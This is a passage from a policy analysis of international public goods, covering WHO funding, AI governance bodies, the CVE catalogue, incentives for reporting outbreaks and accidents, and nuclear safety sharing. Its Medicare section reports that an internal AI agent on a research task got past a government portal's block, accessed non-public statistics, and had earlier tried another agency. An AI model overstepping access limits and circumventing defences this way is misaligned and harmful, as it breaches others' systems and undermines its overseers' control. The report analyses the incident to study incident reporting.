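The WHO had little money ready for emergencies. Its Contingency Fund for Emergencies, which pays for the first days of a response before donors can answer an appeal, is supposed to hold 100 million dollars. In May it held less than 20 million, a record low, and Maria Van Kerkhove, the WHO's acting head of epidemic management, called it "dangerously low". The wider emergency programme was 553 million dollars short.

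The United States shares responsibility for the empty fund with Germany, whose contributions fell much more in 2025, according to records published by the WHO. Between 2015 and 2025, Germany gave 138 million dollars and the United States 50 million, an average of about 12.6 million and 4.5 million a year. In 2025, up to early December, Germany gave 110,000 dollars and the United States gave nothing. The fund received 10.6 million dollars in total, 88 percent of it from Norway, Ireland and Canada.

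The staff cuts are easier to link to the withdrawal, which was the main reason for the smaller budget. An independent committee that oversees the WHO's emergency work warned that the organisation risked repeating a mistake it made after the 2008 financial crisis, when it cut its emergency teams. A few years later, Ebola killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa.

That epidemic got out of control even though the United States was then a member of the WHO and its largest donor. How fast Ebola spreads also depends on the strain, how long it circulates before anyone notices, and whether health workers can safely reach the sick. The withdrawal left the WHO with fewer people and less money to fight the 2026 outbreak, which very probably weakened the response. But neither the record growth rate nor any particular number of cases can be attributed to the withdrawal.

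To go further, one would have to compare the delay between the first infections and the first alarm with the delay in earlier outbreaks, and then separate the effect of the WHO cuts from that of closing USAID. Separating these effects would be difficult even with good data, because the cuts and the closure happened within months of each other and affected many of the same places.

### AI cooperation without American support

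In AI, the United States withheld its political support more than its money. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. A year later, in New Delhi, the United States signed a declaration with China and more than 80 other governments. That text was voluntary, which probably made it easier to accept.

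The United States also stayed in the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. It had hosted the network's first meeting in November 2024. In June 2025 it renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. That December the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator.

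The new names reflect a change in priorities in both the United States and Britain, which had renamed its own body the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The two institutes kept working together, for example by testing OpenAI's models for security flaws.

The *International AI Safety Report* is a better test, because the United States backed its first edition, in January 2025, but not its second, in February 2026. The report, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. The second edition still came out, with contributions from more than 100 experts and the backing of around 30 countries and international organisations. Britain had provided the secretariat from the beginning, so no other country had to take over the work.

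Singapore organised meetings on AI safety research in April 2025 and May 2026. The second produced the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They include people from the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, the European Union's AI Office, an Indian ministry and a Chinese government research academy. The list names no American government agency, but it includes employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance.

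American expertise was still available because many American experts work for companies and universities, which can take part without their government. The WHO's situation was very different, because the American health officials on its committees had to stop serving once the government recalled them.

Two other bodies have a more political purpose. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly decided to set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI. It approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. The American refusal did not stop other governments from creating institutions, and it may have helped China present itself as the more cooperative power.

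But none of these bodies can replace the United States where it matters most, because they can't require OpenAI or Anthropic to take precautions. They can only review evidence and recommend precautions, many of which the contributors to the Singapore Consensus agree on. Scientific reviews cost little and need only a few willing countries, while control over a developer belongs mainly to the country where it is based. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal, neither the UN panel nor the network of institutes had the authority to order tighter containment in California.

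Other governments have some influence of their own because they can refuse companies access to their markets. This works better for products on sale than for a model a company is still testing internally. For internal testing, the prediction that nobody steps in seems about right.

### The catalogue of software flaws

The third case, which lasted about a day, involved a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Since 1999, it has given each publicly known software flaw its own number. The Windows flaw that WannaCry used to spread, for example, is CVE-2017-0144. Companies issuing patches, governments publishing warnings and hospitals scanning their computers can use the number to confirm that they are dealing with the same flaw.

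MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, runs the CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and the American cybersecurity agency CISA pays for it. More than 400 organisations around the world assign the numbers that identify each vulnerability, but the central system depends on a single contract with the US government. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned the catalogue's board that the contract would expire the next day. After a public outcry, CISA extended it until March 2026, and the catalogue never went offline.

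Alternatives appeared almost at once. On 16 April, members of the catalogue's board announced a CVE Foundation to move the catalogue to an independent non-profit with more than one source of funding. Luxembourg's national computer incident response centre set up a system in which organisations can issue vulnerability numbers without a central authority. In May, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its own vulnerability database.

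Much of this replacement, which looks like the fastest of the three, was already under way. The founders of the CVE Foundation had spent a year planning it. A European directive from 2022 had required ENISA to build its database, so the European Union would have had one even if MITRE's contract had never been in doubt. The database refers to flaws by their CVE numbers, so it is more of a supplement to the CVE system than a substitute for it.

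A catalogue like this belongs in Barrett's category of coordination, so several replacements could be worse than one. If the United States stops paying for laboratories, five new donors are better than one, but five new catalogues could give the same flaw five numbers, and somebody comparing a warning with a list of patches could miss it. The new systems have tried to avoid this by staying compatible with CVE numbers, which is easiest while there is one main catalogue.

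In September 2025, CISA published plans to stay in charge of the catalogue and consider more varied sources of funding. Its critics would prefer that no single government make the decision. Both positions are reasonable. A single sponsor keeps the numbering consistent but can withdraw. With several sponsors, the catalogue would be less likely to lose all its support, though they would have to agree on who pays.

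### Comparing the three cases

| | What the United States stopped providing | Who stepped in | How much they replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO | 490 to 680 million dollars a year, and its experts | Other members through higher dues, China, Switzerland, foundations | At most about half of the money, and possibly less than a fifth |
| AI science | Political backing for reports and panels | Britain, Singapore, the UN, individual scientists | Nearly all |
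| Control of American AI developers | Agreement to international commitments | Nobody with similar authority | Almost nothing |
| CVE catalogue | Nothing in the end, though funding nearly lapsed | The CVE Foundation, Luxembourg, ENISA | Not tested |

Nye's 2020 wording, "will not be produced", fits only one of the cases tested, the control of American developers. Other countries have no legal authority to control those developers, so they aren't free-riding on the United States to save money. His 2017 wording, "under-produced", fits the WHO well.

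Cost explains part of the pattern. A scientific report needs a secretariat and some willing experts' time, so a country like Britain or Singapore can afford to sponsor one even if every other country free-rides. Replacing half a billion dollars a year is a much larger commitment, and no government has volunteered to make it.

Preparation seems to matter at least as much. WHO members had agreed in 2022 to raise their dues. Britain was already running the secretariat of the AI safety report, and governments had agreed in 2024 to create the UN panel. The plans for the CVE Foundation and the European database also came before the scare. Most of what filled the gaps, or was ready to, began while the United States was still paying. The new promises in 2025 were smaller or vaguer, and the largest, China's, is the hardest to trace.

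This makes the results less encouraging for countries that plan to wait and see whether a leader leaves. WHO members approved an increase they had been discussing for years within four months, but after 17 months no one had taken over the American share.

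## Reporting outbreaks, accidents and AI incidents across borders

An email warning of an outbreak, a radiation leak or a runaway AI agent costs almost nothing to send and can protect people in many countries. Governments and companies still send such warnings late or not at all, because reporting a problem often harms whoever reports it.

### Why cheap warnings arrive late

If a government reports a dangerous new disease, other countries can test travellers and prepare their hospitals, but they may also cancel flights and refuse its exports. A company that reports an accident can face lawsuits, an investigation and bad publicity. The reporter may suffer these losses, L, but it may also receive help, worth H, and some benefit of its own, B, for example because its citizens take precautions sooner.

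Hiding the event avoids the losses only if nobody finds out. Let p be the chance of discovery and F the penalty for having hidden it, including lost trust. A government that reports ends up with H + B − L, while one that hides can expect −p(L + F). Reporting is therefore the better choice if

H + B + pF > (1 − p)L

The left side adds up the help, the reporter's own benefit and the expected penalty for hiding. The right side is the loss that hiding is expected to avoid. Neither side includes the value of the warning to everyone else, so a purely self-interested reporter ignores it.

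Suppose reporting would cost a country 500 million dollars in trade and tourism, but bring 50 million in help and 100 million in other benefits. If the country stays silent, there is a 20 percent chance that it is discovered, loses the 500 million anyway and pays a 100 million penalty. Reporting is therefore worth 170 million, including the 20 million expected penalty it avoids, but adds 400 million in expected losses. The government keeps quiet, even if its warning would save other countries billions. Any one of the following changes would bring it to the point of reporting.

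| Change | From | To about |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller losses | 500 million dollars | 212 million |
| More help | 50 million dollars | 280 million |
| Larger penalty | 100 million dollars | 1.25 billion |
| More likely discovery | 20% | 58% |

The penalty has to rise so much because the government expects to face it only one time in five. Raising the chance of discovery works better because it makes the penalty more likely and reduces what the government can save by hiding the event.

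Countries paid too little into the warning fund because most of the benefit went to others. With reporting, other countries again get most of the benefit, but they also determine much of the harm to the country that reports, since they decide how harshly to react. A government that dreads deciding whether to report can avoid the decision by not looking for incidents. If it runs few laboratories, it will have few outbreaks to report, and nobody can easily prove that it knew about the rest.

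### From three diseases to any emergency

The WHO's first reporting rules, from 1951, required members to report cholera, plague and yellow fever within 24 hours, but the WHO had no power to enforce them. According to *Impediments to global surveillance of infectious diseases*, an article in the WHO's journal, countries often did not report outbreaks because they feared an overreaction that would hurt travel and trade.

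Governments had reason to worry about the economic effects of reporting outbreaks. Peru reported cholera in 1991 and lost hundreds of millions of dollars in exports and tourism. A 1994 plague outbreak in Surat, India, killed fewer than a hundred people but cost the country about 2 billion dollars. *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*, a briefing note from the Geneva Graduate Institute, describes how these two outbreaks and the 1995 Ebola outbreak in Zaire led the WHO to begin revising its rules.

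The revision was still unfinished when severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) appeared in southern China in November 2002. On 11 February 2003, almost three months after the earliest known case, China gave the WHO its first figures, 305 cases and five deaths. Ten days later an infected doctor checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. SARS eventually killed 774 people. The Chinese government had concealed cases without breaking the old reporting rule, which covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

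The new International Health Regulations, which WHO members adopted in 2005, took effect in June 2007. They cover any event that might become an international emergency, including a chemical or radiation accident.

1. Each country must be able to detect unusual illness and deaths and pass the information to its national authorities.
2. The authorities assess an urgent report within 48 hours. They ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions.
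3. If the answer to any two questions is yes, the country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza is always notifiable.
4. The WHO can also use newspapers, doctors and other unofficial sources. When it asks a country to verify such a report, the country has 24 hours to give a first reply.
5. If the country refuses to cooperate and the danger is large enough, the WHO can share what it knows with other countries.
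6. The director-general can declare an international emergency, after hearing from a committee of experts, and recommend what countries should do.

The unofficial sources are the biggest change from the old system because they raise p. The regulations also try to lower L by requiring any country that refuses entry to travellers or goods, or delays them for more than a day, to send the WHO its reasons within 48 hours. But the regulations contain no fines for hiding an outbreak or overreacting to one, so F is mainly embarrassment.

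COVID-19 showed how the unofficial route works. On 31 December 2019 the WHO picked up internet reports of pneumonia in Wuhan, and the next day it asked China for information. China answered on 3 January, which was later than the regulations allow but much faster than the months it had taken with SARS. A quick first answer can still be incomplete, and Chinese officials did not publicly confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

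### Can't report or won't report?

A country may report an outbreak late because it lacks laboratories, which money and training can remedy, or because its government would rather keep quiet. The political scientist Catherine Worsnop tested the second explanation in *Concealing Disease* (2019), using a dataset on how quickly countries reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. She found evidence that unwillingness to report also causes delays, and criticised policymakers for largely ignoring this cause.

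A study like this is difficult because countries with weak laboratories often also have fragile economies, and so have more to fear from a trade ban. Outbreaks that governments hide completely also never enter the dataset, and no statistical method can fill that gap, so the true effect of unwillingness could be larger than the measured one.

*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* covers 347 outbreaks, more than half of them in Africa, and compares how quickly people discovered outbreaks before and after the new regulations took effect. An earlier study by Chan and colleagues (2010), which covered the years up to 2009, found that the median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to 14, and the median time until the public heard about it from 40 days to 19. Better laboratories, the spread of the internet and the new regulations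 could all have contributed.

Another way to measure willingness to report is to compare official reports with unofficial ones. ProMED-mail is an email service through which doctors and scientists alert one another to outbreaks. *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks associated with transparency*, a study of influenza reports from 2003 to 2009, measured how far the WHO's reports lagged behind ProMED-mail's. The lag shrank as countries adopted the new regulations, and it was related to civil liberties and human development. But much of the improvement came in 2003, two years before the regulations existed, and the study acknowledges that this may distort its results. Memories of SARS may explain some of the improvement that the study attributes to the regulations.

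The most useful evidence comes from a disease for which the incentives to report changed over time. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* examines reports of meningitis from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca in 1987, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, so countries had more to lose by reporting meningitis. Reporting fell, especially among countries that had reported few cases before. In the late 1990s, a new international scheme began to supply vaccines to countries that reported outbreaks, and countries that had not been reporting started to do so.

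In the inequality, L rose first and H rose later, and reporting moved in the predicted direction both times. Other things were changing in Africa over those decades, so the size of either effect is uncertain. But a lack of laboratories can't easily explain the fall in reporting, since a change in Saudi Arabia's visa rules wouldn't usually reduce the number of laboratories in other countries.

### The penalty for finding Omicron

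On 24 November 2021 South Africa told the WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, which scientists there and in Botswana had identified. The WHO named it Omicron two days later. By then Britain had already stopped flights from six southern African countries, and the United States was about to restrict travel from eight. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for being good at genetic sequencing.

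The bans were also late. The Dutch health institute later found Omicron in samples from 19 and 23 November, before South Africa raised the alarm. A government that closed its border to southern Africa but not to the Netherlands therefore reduced only part of the risk.

Governments had some reason to impose the bans, since nobody knew in November 2021 how deadly the variant was, and even a week's delay might have helped hospitals to prepare. But each government gets whatever protection its own ban gives, while the harm from discouraging the next report falls on every country. Not overreacting is therefore also a public good, in Barrett's category of mutual restraint, and each country is tempted to leave it to the others.

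South African researchers kept reporting new variants after Omicron, announcing two more sub-variants, BA.4 and BA.5, within months. This may be partly because a scientist who discovers a variant gains professional credit, while hotels and airlines suffer most of the resulting losses. A country is more likely to be open if the people who benefit most from reporting can publish without asking those who lose most from it.

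### The amended regulations

The latest version of the International Health Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025. The system includes 196 countries, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). The amendments create a new level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require each country to name an authority to implement the regulations. They also set up a committee to help countries comply and a mechanism to coordinate funding for poorer ones.

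The United States started this process, according to Burci (2026) in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*. Its first proposals, in January 2022, would have given countries tighter deadlines and let the WHO share unconfirmed information sooner. Other members removed most of these changes during the negotiations. The United States had tried to lead where reporting is weakest, but too few other countries followed.

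Amendments to the regulations bind every country that does not object in time. The deadline for rejecting them or entering a reservation was 19 July 2025, according to an answer to the UK Parliament, and the United States rejected them that month. The rejection has little direct effect on reporting, because the 2005 version also requires countries to notify within 24 hours. The American departure from the WHO probably does more damage through H, because a government deciding whether to report an outbreak can expect less help when the WHO's emergency fund is nearly empty, as it was when Ebola spread in 2026.

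### Chernobyl and the radiation alarm

The reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told nobody abroad. On the morning of 28 April, radiation monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, detected contamination on a worker's shoes. Swedish experts soon ruled out a leak at their own plant and used the wind direction to trace the radiation to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government issued a short statement that evening.

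That statement resulted from monitors Sweden had installed to protect its own workers, not from a treaty or the actions of a great power. Once the monitors had picked up the radiation, p was close to 1. At p = 1 the right side of the inequality is zero, so even a very secretive government gains nothing by staying silent.

Countries negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months of the Chernobyl explosion, and it took effect in October 1986. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release could cross a border and matter for safety in another country. The country where the accident happens must notify countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, and then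 add what it knows about the cause, the amount of radiation and the weather.

The convention leaves much to the judgement of the reporting country. It sets no deadline in hours and doesn't define how much radiation matters for safety. It covers military reactors, but countries may choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. It has no penalty for failing to report. It doesn't cover accidents that stay within one country's borders, even if other countries run the same type of reactor and could learn from them.

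In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal that comes from nuclear fuel. The amounts were too small to endanger Europeans. Scientists concluded that it had most likely come from the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses fuel at a site called Mayak, but Russia denied responsibility and no country has ever reported an accident. Nobody could prove who was responsible. Monitoring makes it pointless to hide an accident only if it can identify the source as well as the hazard.

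### The Medicare breach

AI incidents are harder to detect from outside than a radioactive cloud. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 had started with an ordinary research task about medical spending. When the portal blocked it, the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It uses emails and text messages from the Australian parliament to show how the time was spent.

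| Stage | Date it ended in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had documented it | 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Australia | 10 September | At least 29 |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office knew | 19 September | 9 |
| From then until the public knew | 24 September | 5 |

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, read it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts first, and that it had since learned to inform people even when its information is incomplete. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

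The harm was slight. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He was much more critical of the delay.

OpenAI reported even though it could expect no help from Australia, the chance of discovery from outside was low, and no law clearly threatened it with a penalty for silence. Reporting also exposed it to a possible criminal investigation. By the inequality, it should have kept quiet unless B was large. A company that wants governments as customers has a reason to look trustworthy, and many of its staff may have thought that the victims deserved to know. Because it had more than 100 organisations worldwide to notify about similar incidents, OpenAI also had to assume that the story would come out eventually.

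A legal reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had had to report within three days of documenting the breach, Australia would have heard at least 26 days sooner. But the three days would not have begun until after the first stage, which may have been the longest. The government's handling added nine more days. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that official procedures suited malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise something this unusual.

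Finding incidents can cost much more than reporting them. By October OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day, a rate of over $180 million a year, to search its records for other incidents, using about 7,000 specialised chips. A rule that punishes companies only for hiding incidents they know about gives them a reason to search less.

### Who has to report AI incidents

The main rules on AI incidents in late 2026 come from the European Union and California. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has added a voluntary framework for describing incidents the same way everywhere.

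| | EU AI Act and its code of practice | California's SB 53 | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train | Any government or organisation that wants to use it |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services | Nobody in particular |
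| What | Deaths, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, serious cybersecurity breaches, disruption of critical infrastructure | Catastrophic harm, death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 29 items of information, seven of them compulsory |
| How soon | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | No deadline |
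| Maximum fine | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | 1 million dollars per violation | None |

The European deadlines come from the voluntary code of practice. The Act itself requires reports "without undue delay". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. The Act separately requires reports of incidents with high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but the EU moved to postpone its rules for these systems until at least December 2027.

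None of this clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia. California's law would probably not have applied, because nobody died or was injured, and the agent got around a website's defences rather than deceiving OpenAI in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. The European category of serious cybersecurity breaches comes closer to fitting, but a report under it would have gone to Brussels.

The nuclear convention is better designed in this respect because it requires the country of origin to tell the countries that may be affected, while the AI rules require a company to tell a regulator. California's emergency office may pass reports on to other American authorities, but it has no duty to warn the Australian government. Traditional data-breach laws don't ensure a warning either, because they usually place the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the break-in, which in this case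 didn't know the break-in had happened.

Australia's government intends to introduce legislation in 2027 that would let a new regulator impose "significant penalties" on companies that do not rapidly notify the government of incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Britain may also introduce such a requirement. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of mandatory incident reporting among the gaps in British law.

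OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that they would welcome mandatory reporting. This makes sense even for a self-interested company, because a developer that reports voluntarily looks worse than a competitor that stays silent, and a rule that applies to everyone removes that disadvantage. They may not welcome every version of the rule, particularly one with short deadlines and criminal penalties.

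### Protecting those who report

American aviation has the best-known system for encouraging people to report their own mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for telling the other airlines.

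The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA took over as a neutral recipient, and its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. If the pilot broke a rule unintentionally and sent the report within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, or pilots with another violation in the previous five years.

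The system works by lowering L, which is possible because the FAA controls most of the pilot's loss. Nobody has similar control over what a country loses by reporting an outbreak. The WHO can't order tourists to visit a country with cholera, and keeping the report confidential would defeat the purpose of the warning. AI incidents fall somewhere in between, since a regulator can waive its own fines but can't stop customers from leaving.

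Anonymous reports can also fail to warn victims. Pilots can learn from a near miss without knowing who was flying, but Services Australia needed to know that somebody had broken into its server. An AI incident reporting system would therefore need two channels, one to warn the victim quickly and confidentially, and another to share the technical lessons with every developer later, without the names. California's law provides part of the second channel by requiring the state's emergency office to publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

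The Australian review recommends an approach similar to aviation's. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes its recommendation to explore protections for developers who disclose incidents and near misses, similar to the country's "Limited Use" rules. Those rules restrict how agencies can use information that a company volunteers about a cyberattack, so that the company can ask for help without that information being used as evidence against it.

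Another recommendation, that the government consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, could have the opposite effect. L would rise sharply if a company's own report could start a prosecution. The two recommendations are compatible if prosecutors can't use the report itself and have to prove carelessness from other evidence. The aviation rule similarly forgives honest mistakes that pilots report but punishes recklessness whether or not they report it.

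### Paying for the warning, or catching those who hide it

Compensation encourages farmers to report outbreaks early. It works for poultry farmers in the United States, where the government pays for healthy birds it has to kill because of bird flu but not for birds that have already died. A farmer who reports early therefore gets more money than one who waits. However, a fully insured farmer has less reason to keep the virus out, and the government has tried to limit this problem by requiring large farms to have biosecurity plans.

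Countries have nothing comparable for a lost tourist season. The World Bank ran an insurance scheme for pandemics from 2017, but its bonds paid out only after a disease had killed many people and crossed a border. When Ebola struck the Democratic Republic of Congo in 2018, the insurance paid nothing because too few people had died in a second country. Such a payment can help with the response but gives nobody a reason to report early. In the worked example, an extra 230 million dollars in help would be enough to get a report worth billions. Organising the payment in advance is the hard part, because every country would benefit from the warning but would rather the others paid.

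| Design | What it changes | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for those who report | Lowers L | Aviation, where the regulator controls the punishment | Can't prevent losses that customers or foreign governments impose |
| Compensation | Raises H | Livestock diseases, vaccines for meningitis | Can reward carelessness |
| Penalties for hiding | Raises F | Companies with sales in the regulator's market | Weak when the chance of discovery is low |
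| Independent detection | Raises p | Radiation, increasingly pathogens | May not identify the source |

Independent detection doesn't need the reporter's cooperation. It can also follow the best-effort rule, because one good network can warn the whole world, even if a smaller country runs it. In the late 1990s, Canada built the Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which searched news reports in several languages for signs of disease. It picked up signs of an unusual illness in China in November 2002, months before the official report on SARS. But the country that runs a network can also withdraw its warnings, as Canada did when it stopped international alerts in May 2019, about seven months before COVID-19 appeared.

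### Where the largest country matters

Nye's argument is weakest for the systems that detect outbreaks and accidents. Sweden exposed Chernobyl and Canada noticed SARS, both at a cost a medium-sized country could easily afford. Rules don't need a dominant sponsor either, provided that most countries see some benefit in them. The reporting duty in the health regulations remained in force after the American departure, and the EU wrote its AI rules without American leadership.

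The largest country matters more for the reaction to a report, because its tourists, importers and airlines account for a large share of the losses an honest government faces. Suppose the United States and its closest partners cause 200 of the 500 million dollars in losses in the worked example. If they credibly promise not to impose needless bans, the expected loss avoided by hiding falls from 400 to 240 million. The government would then need an extra 70 million in help before reporting became worthwhile, compared with 230 million without the promise. The United States did the opposite with Omicron under a president who supported the WHO, which shows that membership of an organisation does not ensure restraint.

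For AI, the largest country also controls much of p. A Swedish monitor could detect Soviet radiation without Soviet permission, but the evidence of what an OpenAI agent did in June was mostly in OpenAI's own logs. Services Australia could have monitored its server more closely, and Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. These measures would catch some intrusions, but they would rarely show which company's agent was responsible or reveal a dangerous failure that never left the laboratory.

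Australia can fine a developer that sells its products there and fails to report a known incident. But checking what the developer knows, and whether it has looked for incidents, takes access to records and staff that are mostly in the United States. The company can grant that access voluntarily, but the American government is in the best position to require it.

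## Sharing safety technology and common controls

A reporting system warns other countries after something has gone wrong. Countries can also make accidents abroad less likely by sharing locks, tests or methods that work. The main difficulty in sharing with an ally is deciding who pays, while a country that helps a rival must also consider whether it is strengthening an opponent.

### When it pays to make a rival safer

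Suppose a rival's technology has a yearly chance p₀ of causing an accident that would cost another country D. If that country shares its safety technology, the chance falls to p₁. Sharing is worthwhile for the helper if

(p₀ − p₁) × D > S + C + B

S is the loss from the secrets it reveals, C is the loss from any improvement in the rival's capabilities, and B is the loss from the rival becoming bolder. The left side leaves out what the rival and everyone else gain.

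Suppose a rival keeps 100 missiles on alert, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an unauthorised launch that would cost the helper 500 billion dollars. The yearly risk of such a launch is about 1 percent. Locks that remove 80 percent of that risk would be worth 4 billion dollars a year to the helper, so it should share them unless S, C and B total more than that.

Boldness can also reduce the safety gain. If the rival trusts its new locks enough to keep 300 missiles on alert, the risk is 0.6 percent instead of 0.2 percent, and the locks are worth only 2 billion. With 500 missiles they are worth nothing. In general, a safeguard that removes a share e of the risk per missile stops helping once the rival multiplies its missiles on alert by 1/(1 − e). Cancelling out a lock that removes 80 percent of the risk therefore takes five times as many missiles, while cancelling out one that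 removes 20 percent takes only a quarter more.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock built into a nuclear weapon. The weapon won't work until somebody enters a code, which senior commanders release only after the political leadership has decided to use the weapon. A thief or a rebellious officer can't set it off without the code. Other features keep weapons from exploding in a fire or a plane crash.

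In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks called permissive action links (PALs) for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. The Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described them in a public speech that December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that the United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Sharing them carried little risk because early PALs were simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons, they did not improve missile performance, and the Soviet Union already had its missiles on alert.

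Later cases were harder.

| Country | What the United States did | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Shared the basic designs of PALs | Little, because the locks were simple |
| France, 1970s | Gave secret advice on nuclear weapons, partly by commenting on French plans | American secrecy laws |
| China, 1990s | Declined to share PALs | Fear of revealing too much about American warheads |
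| Pakistan, after 2001 | Gave equipment and training, but no PALs | Secrecy, treaty obligations and Pakistani suspicion |

The help to Pakistan had cost almost 100 million dollars by 2007, according to the New York Times, and included helicopters and night-vision goggles. Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapons, and such distrust can keep a recipient from installing a safeguard even when it is free and effective.

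The risk that safety technology would embolden its recipient was a more serious worry with Pakistan than with the Soviet Union. Analysts believed that Pakistan stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which is a crude but effective safeguard. Reliable locks might have encouraged it to store them together, ready for use.

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding attributed success and failure in such cases largely to the complexity of the technology. A country can pass on a simple safeguard as a general idea, which the recipient's engineers then develop themselves. A complex safeguard depends on tacit knowledge, practical know-how that engineers learn by working together and can't easily write down. Sharing it requires long contact between the two countries' experts, during which they may reveal secrets. Governments are more likely to allow this if the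 experts already trust each other.

This fits the American record better than an explanation based on hostility alone. The Soviet Union in 1962 was a much more dangerous opponent than China in the 1990s, yet the Soviet Union got the help and China did not. But with so few cases, the effect of complexity is hard to separate from everything else that changed over thirty years. PALs became more complicated, but American politics changed too. In 1999, for instance, a congressional report accused China of stealing warhead designs, and exchanges between American and Chinese weapons laboratories collapsed.

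Sharing an idea instead of a device reduces two of the problems. The helper doesn't have to reveal its own design, and the recipient doesn't have to worry about hidden switches in equipment it built itself. This only works if the recipient has good engineers and enough money.

### Paying to secure Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it had roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons, and the new governments could barely pay the people guarding them. In 1992 an engineer at a research institute near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the police caught him only by chance. Protection against nuclear theft is a weakest-link public good, meaning that it depends on the least secure site, so more guards at US nuclear sites would not have helped.

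In November 1991, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to let the Pentagon spend up to 400 million dollars from its own budget on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. This effort became the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which cost around 400 million dollars a year for two decades, or about a tenth of a percent of American defence spending. The Department of Energy paid separately for fences, detectors and better accounting to protect nuclear materials.

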